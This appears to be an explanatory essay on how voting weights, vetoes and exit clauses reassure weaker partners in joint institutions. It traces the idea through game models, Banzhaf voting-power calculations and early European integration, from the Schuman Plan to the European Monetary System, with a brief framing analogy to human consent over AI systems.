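# Voice and veto rights as reassurance to weaker partners, from European integration to AI

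## What a weaker partner gains from a voice or a veto

Voice rights let a member of a joint institution influence its decisions, and veto rights let a member block them. Political scientists study these rights mostly in international organisations, where states of very unequal size make some decisions together. A small state that joins a large one in a trade bloc, an alliance or a currency usually expects to gain, but the large state may come to run the institution for its own benefit. The weaker party here is the one that could obtain less if the arrangement broke down.

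One explanation for why weaker states still join is the rules for making joint decisions. A voice opportunity is a rule that gives a weaker partner an effective say in those decisions. Joseph Grieco (1995) proposed the term and the hypothesis that such rules helped to bring European states into monetary union in *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme*. A veto goes further by giving one party the right to stop a joint decision, which leaves things as they are.

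The same question now applies to people and AI systems. A system that acts on its own, and may in time outperform its users at many tasks, could leave those users in a position like the weaker partner's. Developers can require human consent before such a system acts, and people then need to know how much that consent protects them.

### Why a small state may refuse a good bargain

In an invented case, Norland has 80 million people, and its neighbours Estmark and Velia have 10 million each. The three consider a customs union, in which they would drop tariffs on one another's goods and charge a common tariff on goods from everywhere else. All three would be richer for it. But Norland has a steel industry, while the other two buy their steel overseas, so once the union exists Norland will want a high common tariff on steel. That would benefit its mills but make steel more expensive for builders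 in Estmark and Velia.

Norland's government can promise to keep the steel tariff low, and it may mean it. But later governments will also have to keep that promise, after Estmark's factories have adapted to Norland's market and cannot easily change back. Estmark faces a commitment problem, in which a promise fails to persuade because the party making it will later have the power and the motive to break it.

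In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) worked out the idea for the case of war, asking why states fight at all when both sides lose something by it. He argued that, under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both would prefer to fighting. They can fail to reach it if one party would have an incentive to renege. No authority stands above states to police their agreements, but Fearon thought this too general to explain anything by itself. He held that an explanation must also show how the inability to commit blocks the deal in the particular case.

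The economist John McLaren (1994) proposed such a mechanism for trade between a large country and a small one in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade*. The title refers to Marjorie Bowker, a retired Canadian judge who campaigned in 1988 against her country's free trade agreement with the United States. Some Canadians argued that they had little to lose because Canada could cancel the agreement on six months' notice. Bowker answered that the clause "works both ways". Once Canadian firms had spent heavily to serve American customers, Washington could threaten to cancel whenever it wanted a concession.

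McLaren's model has two countries, two goods and two periods. In the first period, workers permanently choose an industry. In the second, the two governments either fight a trade war or bargain their way to an efficient deal, and everyone knows in advance which it will be. If people expect a deal, the small country's workers crowd into the export industry. The country then depends on the talks succeeding and loses its bargaining power. It can end up worse off than it would be in a trade war it had expected, or with no trade at all. This happens when the two economies are very similar, or when a country's imports are poor substitutes for its exports. Where the economies differ enough and the goods substitute well enough, the ordinary gains from trade outweigh the lost bargaining power. McLaren admitted that the size of these sunk costs is hard to measure in the real world, so the model shows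 that refusing to bargain can be rational, but not how often it is.

Estmark needs reassurance, which means good reason to believe that its partner will not exploit it. Norland's promise does not provide that, but a rule that ends Norland's sole control of the steel tariff might.

### From consultation to exit

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the usual starting point for sorting such rules. Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. They can choose "exit", which means leaving, as a customer does by switching brands, or "voice", which means staying and pressing for improvement. In his account, exit was generally easy unless loyalty held a member back, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money.

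For a small state in a customs union, leaving can easily be harder than complaining, because its factories would lose their market. In a 1945 study that McLaren draws on, Hirschman argued that Nazi Germany had deliberately come to dominate the trade of several small countries so that they would have to make concessions to it.

Rights of increasing strength can give a weaker partner options between staying silent and leaving. The weakest is the right to be consulted. If Norland agrees to consult its neighbours before it changes the steel tariff, Estmark hears of the plan early and can argue against it, but Norland can still go ahead.

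A vote ought to be worth more, but that depends on the count. If each of the three states has one vote and a majority decides, Estmark and Velia can outvote a country four times their combined size, which Norland would hardly accept. It would ask for weighted voting, a rule that gives members different numbers of votes, usually by size. Say that Norland gets six votes and its neighbours two each. Everything now hangs on how many of the ten votes a proposal needs:

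- If it needs six, Norland passes whatever it likes, and the other four votes change nothing.
- If it needs seven, Norland must win over one neighbour. Estmark and Velia together are a blocking minority, the smallest group of members able to defeat a proposal, though Norland can still buy one of them off with a road or a subsidy.
- If it needs nine, Norland and one neighbour fall short with eight, so all three must agree. This amounts to unanimity, a voting rule under which a single vote against defeats a proposal, and each state has a veto.

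Estmark holds a fifth of the votes throughout, but its influence goes from none, to some that depends on Velia, to a complete power to block.

The weights in this example give the small states two fifths of the votes, though they have a fifth of the people. Alessandra Casella's *Participation in a Currency Union* (1992) gives a reason why a real treaty might do the same. The least influence a member will accept should depend on what it could gain by going its own way. In Casella's model of a monetary union, a small economy stays out unless its influence is more than proportional to its size. It also demands a transfer of seigniorage, the revenue from issuing money.

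The last right is the right to leave. It works partly by strengthening the other rights, because a member that could credibly leave gets a better hearing. Its credibility depends on its exit cost, which is what a party loses by leaving an institution or ignoring its rules. Once Estmark has rebuilt its factories around Norland's customers, its exit cost is high. Norland would lose less by leaving, so its threat to leave is more credible.

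### What a veto does not stop

Suppose the founding treaty sets the steel tariff at 5 per cent and requires unanimity to change it. Norland proposes 25 per cent, Estmark votes no, and the tariff stays at 5. If Norland wants the increase badly enough, it will have to offer Estmark something in return for its consent, so Estmark can also use the veto to bargain.

A veto does not protect Estmark from what Norland does alone. Norland can subsidise its own mills, hold Estmark's lorries at the border for days of inspection, or threaten to leave the union. None of these actions needs a joint decision, so Estmark has no chance to vote against them.

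A veto also doesn't help a weaker partner that needs the status quo to change. If Estmark runs short of medicines and needs the common tariff on them cut, it must ask Norland and Velia, and either can refuse. Unanimity gives every member the same power to block, including the strongest. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by the political scientists Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, argues that founders wrote vetoes and exit clauses into treaties to draw weak states in, but that declining great powers now use them to extort concessions or sabotage the organisation. The paper objects to this use by great powers, but holds that vetoes have on the whole kept dissatisfied members inside and made them talk.

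### The bargain at the founding

*Insuring the weak*, a working paper by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, uses a game to model whether small states would stay out of an organisation that lacked safeguards for them. It divides the members into a core, which can push decisions through unless the rule is unanimity, and the weak. The treaty's initial terms are worth θ<sub>C</sub> to the core and θ<sub>W</sub> to the weak, and both get zero if no organisation forms. Once the organisation exists, the core proposes a change of size x, which the core would gain and the weak would lose. The weak can accept the change, block it if they have a veto, or leave. Leaving without a legal right to do so lowers their payoff by w.

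Another quantity, γ, is what the weaker partners gain by breaking away while the core still keeps to the rules. Daßler and colleagues call this the commitment problem, but γ measures the weaker partners' temptation, whereas Norland's promise about steel fails because the stronger partner is tempted to break it.

Suppose the customs union is worth 20 to Norland and θ<sub>W</sub> = 10 to its neighbours together. Leaving is worth γ = 2 to the neighbours if they have a free right to leave, and w = 6 less if they have no safeguards. They will accept any change that leaves them at least as well off as leaving would. With no safeguards, leaving is worth γ − w = −4, so Norland can impose a loss x of up to θ<sub>W</sub> + w − γ = 14 on them. A free right to leave raises the value of leaving to 2, which limits x to θ<sub>W</sub> − γ = 8. A veto keeps x at zero.

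| Rule in the founding treaty | Change x that Norland obtains | Norland's gain | Neighbours' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto, no right to leave | 14 | 34 | −4 |
| Free right to leave | 8 | 28 | 2 |
| Veto | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| No union | none | 0 | 0 |

Estmark and Velia therefore turn down a treaty without safeguards, even though its opening terms would make them richer by 10. If Norland drafts the treaty, it offers a right to leave, which leaves it better off than a veto would, whereas the neighbours would write in a veto. If the union were instead worth less to the neighbours than γ, they would actually use a right to leave, so Norland would offer a veto. If γ were larger than w, the threat to break away would be strong enough on its own, and the neighbours would join without a safeguard.

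The result depends on the assumption that leaving is free once the treaty permits it. If a lawful exit has a cost of 3, the neighbours end up at −1 and stay out, which is another form of Bowker's worry. Daßler and colleagues reply that norms and incomplete information probably keep a real core from taking everything it could.

A larger problem is that the game assumes Norland always obeys the veto. A treaty clause is itself a promise, and the model does not explain why a state that would break a promise about steel would keep one about voting. John Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint, in which a strong party limits its own use of power so that others will cooperate, is one attempt to explain this.

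Actual treaties fit the trade-off between the two safeguards. Daßler and colleagues compared 264 organisations founded between 1944 and 2014. An exit clause appears in 39 of the 94 that decide by unanimity (41 per cent), 70 of the 122 that decide by majority with one vote per member (57 per cent), and 37 of the 48 with weighted voting (77 per cent). The published version, *Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, 2024), adds that the distribution of power among the founders affects whether a treaty contains such safeguards.

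These are correlations, and the working paper makes no causal claim, since founders settle the voting rule and the exit clause at the same time. Evidence of what anyone was thinking has to come from documents rather than a count of clauses. Daßler and colleagues quote one from the founding of the International Monetary Fund in 1944, in which an adviser to the US State Department observed that small nations could withdraw if the others neglected their interests, and that the larger voters knew this, which "acts as a brake" on them. This was one official's view, but he was advising one of the larger voters that the threat of withdrawal would restrain.

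### The argument and four tests

Applied to European integration, the argument is that weaker partners fear domination by a stronger one, and accept integration because binding rules give them an effective say. Each part of this can fail separately. A state may join for money or protection and give little thought to domination, or it may get a say on paper that never alters a decision.

1. Did weaker partners ask for these rights? The record of the negotiations counts for more here than the text of the treaty, because a strong state may want a veto for itself. In the talks on the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor, developing countries feared that weighted voting would favour the rich ones. By the account of Daßler and colleagues, the outcome was majority voting and an exit clause.

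2. Did they refuse to join without them? Governments often say that they will walk away and then sign. The best evidence is a state that stayed out, or stopped the talks, until it got the right.

3. Did the rights change outcomes? Counting vetoes can mislead, since Norland may never propose the 25 per cent tariff if it knows that Estmark will block it. Daßler and colleagues give the same warning about exit clauses that nobody has used. One has to look for what the stronger partner dropped or softened before any vote.

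4. Did the stronger partner comply when that was costly? A large state that respects a veto over a trifle has shown very little. The telling case is one where it badly wanted the decision, had a way round the rule, and kept to the rule anyway.

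## Votes and vetoes in the first European Communities, 1950 to 1966

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany place all their coal and steel output under a common High Authority, in an organisation that other European states could join. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to negotiate. The last three, the Benelux countries, were about to share an institution with two much larger neighbours, and Germany had invaded all three of them ten years earlier. Their officials' notes and their cabinets' decisions are good evidence on whether weaker partners ask for a say and whether they refuse to join without one.

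### What France wanted

The Schuman Plan was a French response to German power. According to *European Integration as a Solution to War* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier 2005), France had first tried to keep Germany weak. In 1946 it proposed that the Allies limit German steel output and send France another 20 million tons of German coal a year. In 1947 the United States insisted that German output rise to the French level and made Marshall aid to France conditional on French consent. Since France could no longer prevent a German recovery, Schuman offered to accept it within an institution that would control both French and German industry.

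France was the stronger partner in 1950, but it expected to become the weaker one. Schuman wrote to the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that any rearmament would show first in higher production of coal, iron and steel, and that pooling control of these would calm French fears. The plan also appealed to Adenauer because it promised to end Allied limits on German industry and let him show neighbouring countries that Germany was peaceful. In a memorandum, the Dutch foreign ministry welcomed the plan because Europe could profit from Germany's strength "without being threatened by it".

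### The Dutch condition

The Dutch cabinet decided on 22 May to take part, with little discussion. Two days later French officials told the Benelux governments that the High Authority would be entirely independent of the governments that appointed it. It would have wide powers over prices, investment and working conditions, and the French had planned no political body to supervise it. According to Van den Elshout's *Nederland en de onderhandelingen over het Schuman-plan* (1989), the Dutch government thought an authority detached from national governments quite unrealistic. It accepted the French invitation but reserved, in writing, the right to go back on the plan's principles if they proved unworkable.

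On 7 June officials from the three countries met in Brussels to prepare. Their minutes are in CVCE's *Summary record of the meeting between Dutch, Belgian and Luxembourg officials* (2003), part of a digital archive at the University of Luxembourg. The Dutch could not accept a High Authority that took final decisions without scrutiny, for example by an international parliament. Baron Snoy of Belgium objected that the others might sacrifice one country to their own interests without any appeal. He argued that a country should not have to submit to decisions it judged harmful to its vital interests, and should answer for its refusal only to its own public. Such a rule would let each state decide for itself when it had a veto. France claimed much the same right fifteen years later. All three delegations also wanted every country to have equal representation on the High Authority, so Luxembourg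 would have counted for as much as West Germany.

These were officials, and nothing they agreed committed their governments. The Dutch prime minister, Willem Drees, however, thought that the Netherlands should join only if the treaty added a Council of Ministers to check the High Authority and protect essential Dutch interests. He had little trust in the French or the Germans, and did not believe that an independent authority would serve the general interest. When the talks in Paris stalled on this point, the head of the Dutch delegation, Dirk Spierenburg, privately told Jean Monnet, the French official who had devised the plan, that the Netherlands would withdraw unless national governments got a role.

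Monnet responded with a compromise in which the High Authority would have the last word on questions that concerned only coal and steel, and a Council of Ministers would have it on questions that affected other parts of the economy. The Dutch had wanted the Council to have the last word on everything. They also asked that the Council be able to extend its own powers by unanimous vote, which the French and Germans refused. But the final treaty required the Council's consent wherever the Dutch cabinet had insisted on it, for instance before the High Authority could impose production quotas in a glut or raise its levy above one per cent of the value of output. Van den Elshout concludes that Dutch pressure left the Community considerably less supranational than intended in the Schuman declaration.

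The Dutch did not ask for a veto on this Council. Their delegation's instructions provided for decisions by qualified majority, as in an earlier Dutch plan for European trade that required three quarters of the votes. This makes sense because in the Dutch proposal the Council heard appeals against the High Authority, whose decision would stand if the Council failed to agree. Under unanimity, a single government could have preserved a decision that the other five wanted to overturn. A Dutch government that wanted to overturn a decision therefore had a better chance under qualified majority.

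Fear of domination was also only one of several Dutch motives for wanting a Council of Ministers. Van den Elshout finds that the Dutch feared the large states would run any supranational body. But ministers also worried that the High Authority would undermine the low wages that kept Dutch exports cheap, or become a cartel that raised the price of steel, and they hoped that a weaker authority might tempt Britain to join.

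Shorter accounts of the talks differ on the Benelux position. CVCE's *The creation of the ECSC* (1997) says the three countries demanded an independent High Authority because they feared domination by a Franco-German axis. Europeana's *Multilateral negotiations* describes them as open to an independent authority but wanting a Council in return. CVCE's *In the Benelux countries* says they feared the authority would have too much discretion. During the talks, Time magazine described the Dutch as the main objectors, who wanted governments to have more of a check on the authority. A small state can consistently want both an authority that takes no orders from Paris or Bonn and some way to appeal against it, and the Brussels minutes contain both ideas. Drees, however, did not believe in an independent authority at all. For the Dutch position, at least, the cabinet's deliberations are a better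 guide than these summaries.

It is uncertain whether they would have walked out. Van den Elshout thinks the threat worked because both sides knew the plan had no chance without Benelux. But the foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, was ready to give way on the Council rather than let the plan fail, and the cabinet settled for less than it had first demanded. The cabinet also had other conditions, including a low common tariff on steel from outside. Then a hard winter brought a coal shortage to the Netherlands, and the government came to value the treaty's promise to give Dutch buyers equal access to the six countries' coal.

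The six signed the treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. It restrained German industry less than some had hoped. The High Authority was meant to keep German growth roughly in balance with that of the other members, but Derek Bok, in a 1955 assessment quoted by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier, pointed to the rapid expansion and the mergers in German steel.

### An army without a veto, and a ceiling with one

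In September 1950, during these talks, the United States called for ten German divisions in NATO's defences. The French premier, René Pleven, replied with a plan for a European army. The resulting treaty for a European Defence Community provided for mixed units, a common budget and a single European defence minister. Leaving would have been hard for a German government, because it would have had to build a separate army from scratch. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier point out that the treaty gave a supranational authority control of national defence with no chance of a veto for 50 years, yet all six foreign ministers signed it and four parliaments approved it.

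The Dutch signature is weak evidence that the treaty's terms had reassured anyone in The Hague, even though small states here appeared to give up far more than coal without asking for a veto. According to Van den Elshout, the Drees cabinet resisted joining the army talks for more than a year, then gave in to pressure from abroad.

The French National Assembly rejected the European Defence Community (EDC) treaty in 1954. Both sides had cited the danger from Germany. Supporters campaigned on the slogan "EDC or the Wehrmacht", while opponents thought the treaty's guarantees would not restrain a rearmed Germany for long.

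West Germany joined NATO instead, by way of the Western European Union, an alliance that also included Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux states. The new arrangement capped the total number of German troops. Germany could exceed the cap only if the alliance's council approved unanimously, so Luxembourg could veto an increase just as France could.

The veto was useful to Germany's neighbours here because they were content with the status quo and Germany might want to change it. The veto could not have stopped a German government that ignored the ceiling, but that danger was remote in 1954 because British, American and French forces were stationed in West Germany.

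### The votes in the Treaty of Rome

After the plan for a European army failed, the Benelux governments proposed a general common market. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier read this, too, as a way of binding Germany. Western Europe's economies grew by 6.7 per cent a year in 1954 and 1955, and West Germany's grew faster, so its neighbours wanted some influence over German economic policy. In February 1956 the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, wrote to the British prime minister that integration was the real way to solve the German problem, and that it would guard Germany against nationalism and the temptation to approach the Russians alone.

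Spaak had a reason to stress the German danger, because he was trying to win over a sceptical British government. The Netherlands had also been pressing for a European common market since 1947 for the sake of its exports. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier reply that trade alone would not have required such a demanding treaty, since Britain was offering a looser free trade area. Their argument is more persuasive for West Germany, which sold 70 per cent of its exports outside the six, than for its small neighbours. Wanting influence over Germany is also not the same as refusing to join without a particular number of votes, and the Dutch ultimatum of 1950 is much better evidence of such a condition than anything in Spaak's letter.

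The six signed the Treaty of Rome in March 1957, creating the European Economic Community. A Council of national ministers would take the main decisions, and a Commission would draft proposals and carry out the rules. Article 148 made a simple majority of members the default, but other articles required unanimity or a qualified majority for particular subjects (CVCE, *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*). A qualified majority required 12 of 17 votes. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Where the treaty did not require a Commission proposal, the 12 votes also had to come from at least four states.

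These weights look generous to the small states, as we would expect from Casella's model of a currency union. Luxembourg had about 300,000 people and West Germany more than 50 million, yet Germany had only four times as many votes. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007) observes in *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace* that strong members of earlier unions had accepted something similar. Prussia had half the population of the Zollverein, the nineteenth-century German customs union, but a quarter of the votes in its legislature.

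The three large states had equal votes, so Germany had the same number as France whatever happened to its economy. The rule did not limit Germany in particular at first, and came to do so only as Germany grew. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier calculate that in 1952 Germany's share of the votes was 9 per cent below its share of the Community's output, while the gap for France was 12 per cent. By 1995 the German gap had grown to 16 per cent and the French one had shrunk to 7.

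### Counting who decides

A voting power index measures how often a member's votes change the result. The version used here is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965. It identifies the decisive members in every possible coalition, or set of states that might vote in favour. A member is decisive if the measure passes with its votes and fails without them.

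Six states can each vote for or against, which gives 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible coalitions. Under the 12-vote rule only 14 of them win:

| Winning coalition | How many | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| All three large states, without both Belgium and the Netherlands | 6 | The three large states |
| All three large states with both Belgium and the Netherlands | 2 | None |
| Two large states with both Belgium and the Netherlands | 6 | All except Luxembourg |

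Each row includes coalitions with and without Luxembourg. In the top row, the large states have 12 votes together and Benelux adds at most three, so if any large state leaves, the total falls to 11 or lower. In the middle row, the total is 16 or 17, and any one member can leave without bringing it below 12. In the bottom row, the total is 12 or 13, so losing a large or medium-sized state defeats the measure.

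France is decisive in all six coalitions of the top row and in four of the six in the bottom row, where it can pair with either Germany or Italy, with or without Luxembourg. That makes 10 decisive votes, and Germany and Italy also have 10 each. Belgium and the Netherlands are decisive only in the bottom row, six times each. The total is 3 × 10 + 2 × 6 = 42 decisive votes. Each large state's share is 10/42, or 23.8 per cent, and Belgium and the Netherlands have 6/42, or 14.3 per cent, each.

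Luxembourg's single vote could not change the result when a measure needed only 12 votes to pass. It would have mattered only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes, and they could not, because each of the other five members had either four votes or two, so any combination of them came to an even number.

Under the condition that four states must agree, the three large states can no longer win on their own, which leaves 13 winning coalitions. If only Luxembourg joins them, it is decisive as the fourth state. Under unanimity only one coalition wins, and every member of it is decisive.

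| Each state's decisive votes, and its share of the total | 12 votes | 12 votes from at least four states | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy | 10 (23.8%) | 9 (21.4%) | 1 (16.7%) |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 6 (14.3%) | 7 (16.7%) | 1 (16.7%) |
| Luxembourg | 0 (0%) | 1 (2.4%) | 1 (16.7%) |

Defeating a measure took six of the 17 votes, and the Benelux states together had only five. The three large states could therefore outvote Benelux on a Commission proposal with exactly the 12 votes they needed. Where the treaty required the votes of four states, the large states had to win over at least one Benelux state, so Benelux could block a measure if it held together. A 1965 treaty merging the Communities' institutions applied the same weights and four-state condition to some provisions of the coal and steel treaty (Dipublico, *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a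 Single Commission*).

The index treats every coalition as equally likely. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier note that it works best on secondary issues, where governments' preferences might as well be random. Their preferences on farm prices were not random. The percentages also show only how influence is divided, not how much can be decided. Luxembourg has a 16.7 per cent share under unanimity, but 63 of the 64 coalitions fail under that rule.

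### Protection through the Commission

The treaty gave the small states less protection when the Council voted on a Commission proposal, but Article 149 made such proposals hard to amend. Ministers could accept a proposal on farm prices, for example, by qualified majority, but they could change it only by unanimity. Suppose the Commission proposed prices that were fair to Dutch dairy farmers, and the three large states wanted to alter them in favour of their own farmers. Those states had the 12 votes needed to accept the proposal as it stood, but to amend it they needed all six governments, including Luxembourg, whose single vote could never change the result of a qualified-majority vote on a Commission proposal.

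The smaller states' protection then depended on the Commission, which could change its own proposal until the Council had acted. The treaty gave the Commission nine members, no more than two from any one state, and forbade them to take instructions from governments. All six governments had to agree on each appointment. But the three large states could still supply six of the nine members, and the Commission decided by majority, so the smaller states were protected only to the extent that commissioners were independent of their home countries.

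### The empty chair

The treaty introduced majority voting in stages. Many decisions on farming and trade needed unanimity for the first eight years, but from 1 January 1966 a qualified majority would be enough. As that date approached, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, clashed with the Commission and the other five governments.

In March 1965 the Commission, under its German president Walter Hallstein, proposed a package of three measures. The package would create a new arrangement to pay for the common farm policy, let the Community keep customs duties and farm levies as its own income, and give its parliamentary assembly more control over the budget. France wanted the farm money, which greatly benefited its farmers, but did not want a richer Commission or a stronger assembly.

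The Council failed to agree by its deadline on the night of 30 June. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, was chairing the meeting and closed it. France then recalled its permanent representative from Brussels and stopped attending the Council. Staying away was effective partly because of Article 148, which allowed the Council to reach a unanimous decision if a member who was present or represented abstained, but made no such allowance for an absent member.

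In September de Gaulle made clear that he also objected to majority voting itself, since France might be outvoted on matters it thought vital. The other five kept meeting and refused to reopen the treaty. The boycott hurt de Gaulle politically at home, where the main farmers' federation urged its members not to support him in the presidential election that December. He needed a second round to win.

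The six foreign ministers met in Luxembourg in January 1966 and agreed on a statement that became known as the Luxembourg compromise. It said that when a majority could decide, but very important interests of one or more members were at stake, the Council would try within a reasonable time to find a solution that everyone could accept. France added its view that in such cases discussion must continue until all agreed. The six recorded that they differed over what should happen if agreement proved impossible, but that this need not stop them from resuming work. The ministers also asked the Commission to consult governments before it adopted important proposals.

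None of this changed Article 148. The other five members had not accepted a right of veto, but France had announced how it would behave, and they knew it might walk out again.

### Why a large state claimed the veto

France was campaigning against its own interests, as measured by the Banzhaf index. Unanimity cut its share of voting power from 23.8 to 16.7 per cent and raised Luxembourg's from zero to 16.7 per cent. Weaker partners do not always want vetoes, however. The small states defended majority voting, the Dutch most firmly, while Spaak looked for a compromise. West Germany and Italy also defended it, so the dispute did not simply divide large states from small ones.

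This is partly because a veto is worth most to a state that can tolerate deadlock. Once the farm policy was in place, France had more to lose from changes to it than from delay. The Netherlands depended more heavily on trade with its neighbours and wanted the common market completed, which required new laws.

Defenders of the small states' position add that the Commission's sole right of proposal protected these states better than the veto did. The voting rules support this claim. Under majority voting, the Council could accept a proposal more easily than it could rewrite one, so governments had a reason to take what the Commission offered. Under unanimity, both required all six votes, and the Commission lost this advantage. The compromise gave each small state a veto, but Tsebelis and Garrett, in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European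 Union*, describe the Commission's power to set the agenda under it as negligible.

This explains why a small state could reasonably prefer majority voting, but it doesn't show that Dutch ministers reasoned this way. In 1950 the Netherlands had distrusted an independent authority and demanded a council to restrain it. That demand is easier to reconcile with the later Dutch position than it looks, because the High Authority was to make decisions by itself, whereas the Commission mostly proposed them to a Council on which the Netherlands had a vote.

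Better evidence comes from an earlier French offer that the small states turned down. The Fouchet Plan of 1961 would have coordinated the six countries' foreign and defence policies through a council in which every state had a veto, but there would have been no independent commission. Teasdale (2013), in *Fouchet Plan*, recounts that the French position hardened and that the Dutch and Belgian governments wanted to defer the talks until Britain had joined the Communities. The talks deadlocked and never resumed.

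Here two weaker partners held back from an institution that offered them a veto. They did so partly because both valued the tie to the United States, as Britain did. But British membership would also have given them a counterweight to France and Germany, which suggests that they feared domination and did not think a veto was enough to prevent it. This fits Grieco's hypothesis that weaker partners want an effective say better than it fits the idea that they want a right to block.

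### Lawmaking after Luxembourg

The Council now sought agreement among all its members even where the treaty allowed a majority vote. Tsebelis and Garrett describe the result as legislative gridlock, in which national vetoes protected sovereignty but made the Council ineffective. This also weakened the Commission, which had little influence over the laws the Council passed and few new laws to carry out.

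The Court of Justice, by contrast, gained from the national veto. In Tsebelis and Garrett's model, seven governments are placed on a line from number 1, which wants the least integration, to number 7, which wants the most. The Court wants more than any of them. If changing a law takes unanimity, the Court can interpret it almost as government 7 would like, because government 7 will block any attempt to reverse the ruling. If five votes are enough, a coalition of five can overturn any ruling outside the range between governments 3 and 5. Unanimity therefore let each government block new legislation but made it harder to undo judgments it disliked. Tsebelis and Garrett conclude that the Court's freedom to interpret the Treaty of Rome was the main force behind integration in these years.

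They date the gridlock from 1958 to 1987, so it began before the compromise and must have had other causes too. Until the end of 1965, the treaty itself required unanimity on many subjects. The six also kept making laws after the compromise. They completed their customs union in July 1968, ahead of the treaty's timetable, and in 1970, after de Gaulle had left office, they agreed unanimously to give the Community its own income, which the Commission had proposed in 1965. The compromise's full effect is hard to measure, since nobody can say how many laws the Commission never proposed because it expected a veto.

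The veto was also less secure than it had seemed. In May 1982 Britain invoked a vital interest to delay agreement on the annual farm prices while it sought a cut in its budget contribution. The Belgian minister in the chair called a vote, and the majority passed the prices over British objections. Three years later West Germany claimed a vital interest against a cut in cereal prices, and the Council did not override it.

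## Monetary union and the voice opportunities thesis, 1979 to 1995

A government could hold up a European Community decision on cereal prices, but it had no such power over its neighbours' interest rates, which national central banks set. During the 1980s, French and Italian ministers came to complain that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was in effect setting rates for their countries too. A veto could not help them because Germany made this decision alone, so they could get a say only if Germany agreed to make it a joint decision, as it did in the Maastricht Treaty. Joseph Grieco proposed the idea of voice opportunities to explain why Germany's partners wanted this.

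### Fixed exchange rates and German interest rates

The European Monetary System began in March 1979. Its members fixed a central exchange rate for each pair of currencies and promised to keep the market rate within 2.25 per cent of it. Italy had a margin of 6 per cent, and Britain kept the pound out of the arrangement. When a pair of currencies reached the limit, both central banks had to intervene. Governments could change the central rates only if they all agreed.

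These rules were formally even-handed and gave every member a veto over new central rates, but they put more pressure on countries with weak currencies. Suppose investors sell francs for marks until the franc reaches its lower limit. The Bank of France has to buy francs with marks, and eventually it runs out of marks. The Bundesbank has to sell marks for francs, but it can create as many marks as it needs. It can then sell bonds at home to take the extra marks out of circulation, keeping German interest rates unchanged. France has to raise its interest rates or devalue, while Germany does not have to change its policy.

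Where money moves freely, the link between the two countries' interest rates is simple:

i<sub>F</sub> = i<sub>G</sub> + d

Here i<sub>F</sub> and i<sub>G</sub> are the French and German rates, and d is how far investors expect the franc to fall against the mark over the year. If the German rate is 5 per cent and investors expect a fall of 2 per cent, the French rate has to be 7 per cent. If the Bundesbank then raises its rate to 8 per cent to fight German inflation, the French rate has to rise to 10 per cent, even if France is in recession. For most of the 1980s France and Italy loosened this link by restricting how much money people could take abroad, but they gave up the restrictions as part of the single market.

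In principle, another central bank could have led. Seven currencies have only six independent exchange rates between them, so if six central banks use their interest rates to hold those exchange rates steady, the seventh can set its own interest rate freely. The Bundesbank had this freedom because investors trusted it most to keep inflation low.

French and Italian negotiators had foreseen the problem in 1978. They wanted to measure each currency against the ECU, a basket of all the members' currencies, so that Germany would have to adjust if the mark alone rose. Germany insisted on setting limits between each pair of currencies instead. The compromise kept the limits between pairs and added a warning signal based on the basket, but the signal created only a presumption that the government whose currency triggered it would act.

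*Explaining Europe's Monetary Union* (Sadeh and Verdun 2009) recounts that the Bundesbank objected to the system from the outset and obtained the "Emminger letter", named after its president. The letter allowed the bank to go back on its commitments if it judged German price stability to be in danger.

Scholars dispute whether this amounted to German domination. Sadeh and Verdun think the literature easily refutes the idea. They argue that the Bundesbank seldom tried to influence other central banks, and that Germany's money supply and those of its neighbours affected each other. Statistical tests do not support the claim that the Bundesbank determined everyone's interest rates throughout the period, though it probably did between 1983 and 1986 and when governments were changing the central exchange rates.

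But they are arguing against a theory in which a dominant power leads a currency system and lends to the others in a crisis. Part of their evidence is that the Bundesbank left most intervention to other central banks and did not rescue Italy in September 1992 or France in July 1993. Its partners were complaining about much the same thing. A strong partner's decisions can do most of their harm to weaker partners even if it does not intend to dominate them or want to lead.

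### Why France and Italy joined first

France and Italy joined the European Monetary System in 1979 without the symmetry they had asked for, which counts against any claim that weaker partners refuse to join without a say. One explanation is that they wanted lower inflation. A government that ties its currency to the mark makes its promise of stable prices more believable, because breaking that promise means a public devaluation. On this view, German leadership was part of the system's appeal.

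The partners' behavior in the early 1980s fits this. Grieco cites the economists George Alogoskoufis and Christopher Martin, who found that Germany's European partners did not press it to stimulate its economy at the Group of Seven summits between 1982 and 1984. They had less reason to complain about German interest rates while they were trying to bring down inflation themselves.

Leaving later became harder. In March 1983 François Mitterrand's government devalued the franc for the third time in 18 months, and chose to stay in the system and cut spending. According to Sadeh and Verdun, Mitterrand later regretted not leaving in the early 1980s, and explained that his aides had kept warning him that the cost of leaving was rising. France's position resembled Estmark's after it has rebuilt its factories around Norland's customers. France had entered an unequal arrangement partly for the discipline,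 and then found that changing the rules was easier than leaving.

### From more credit to a common bank

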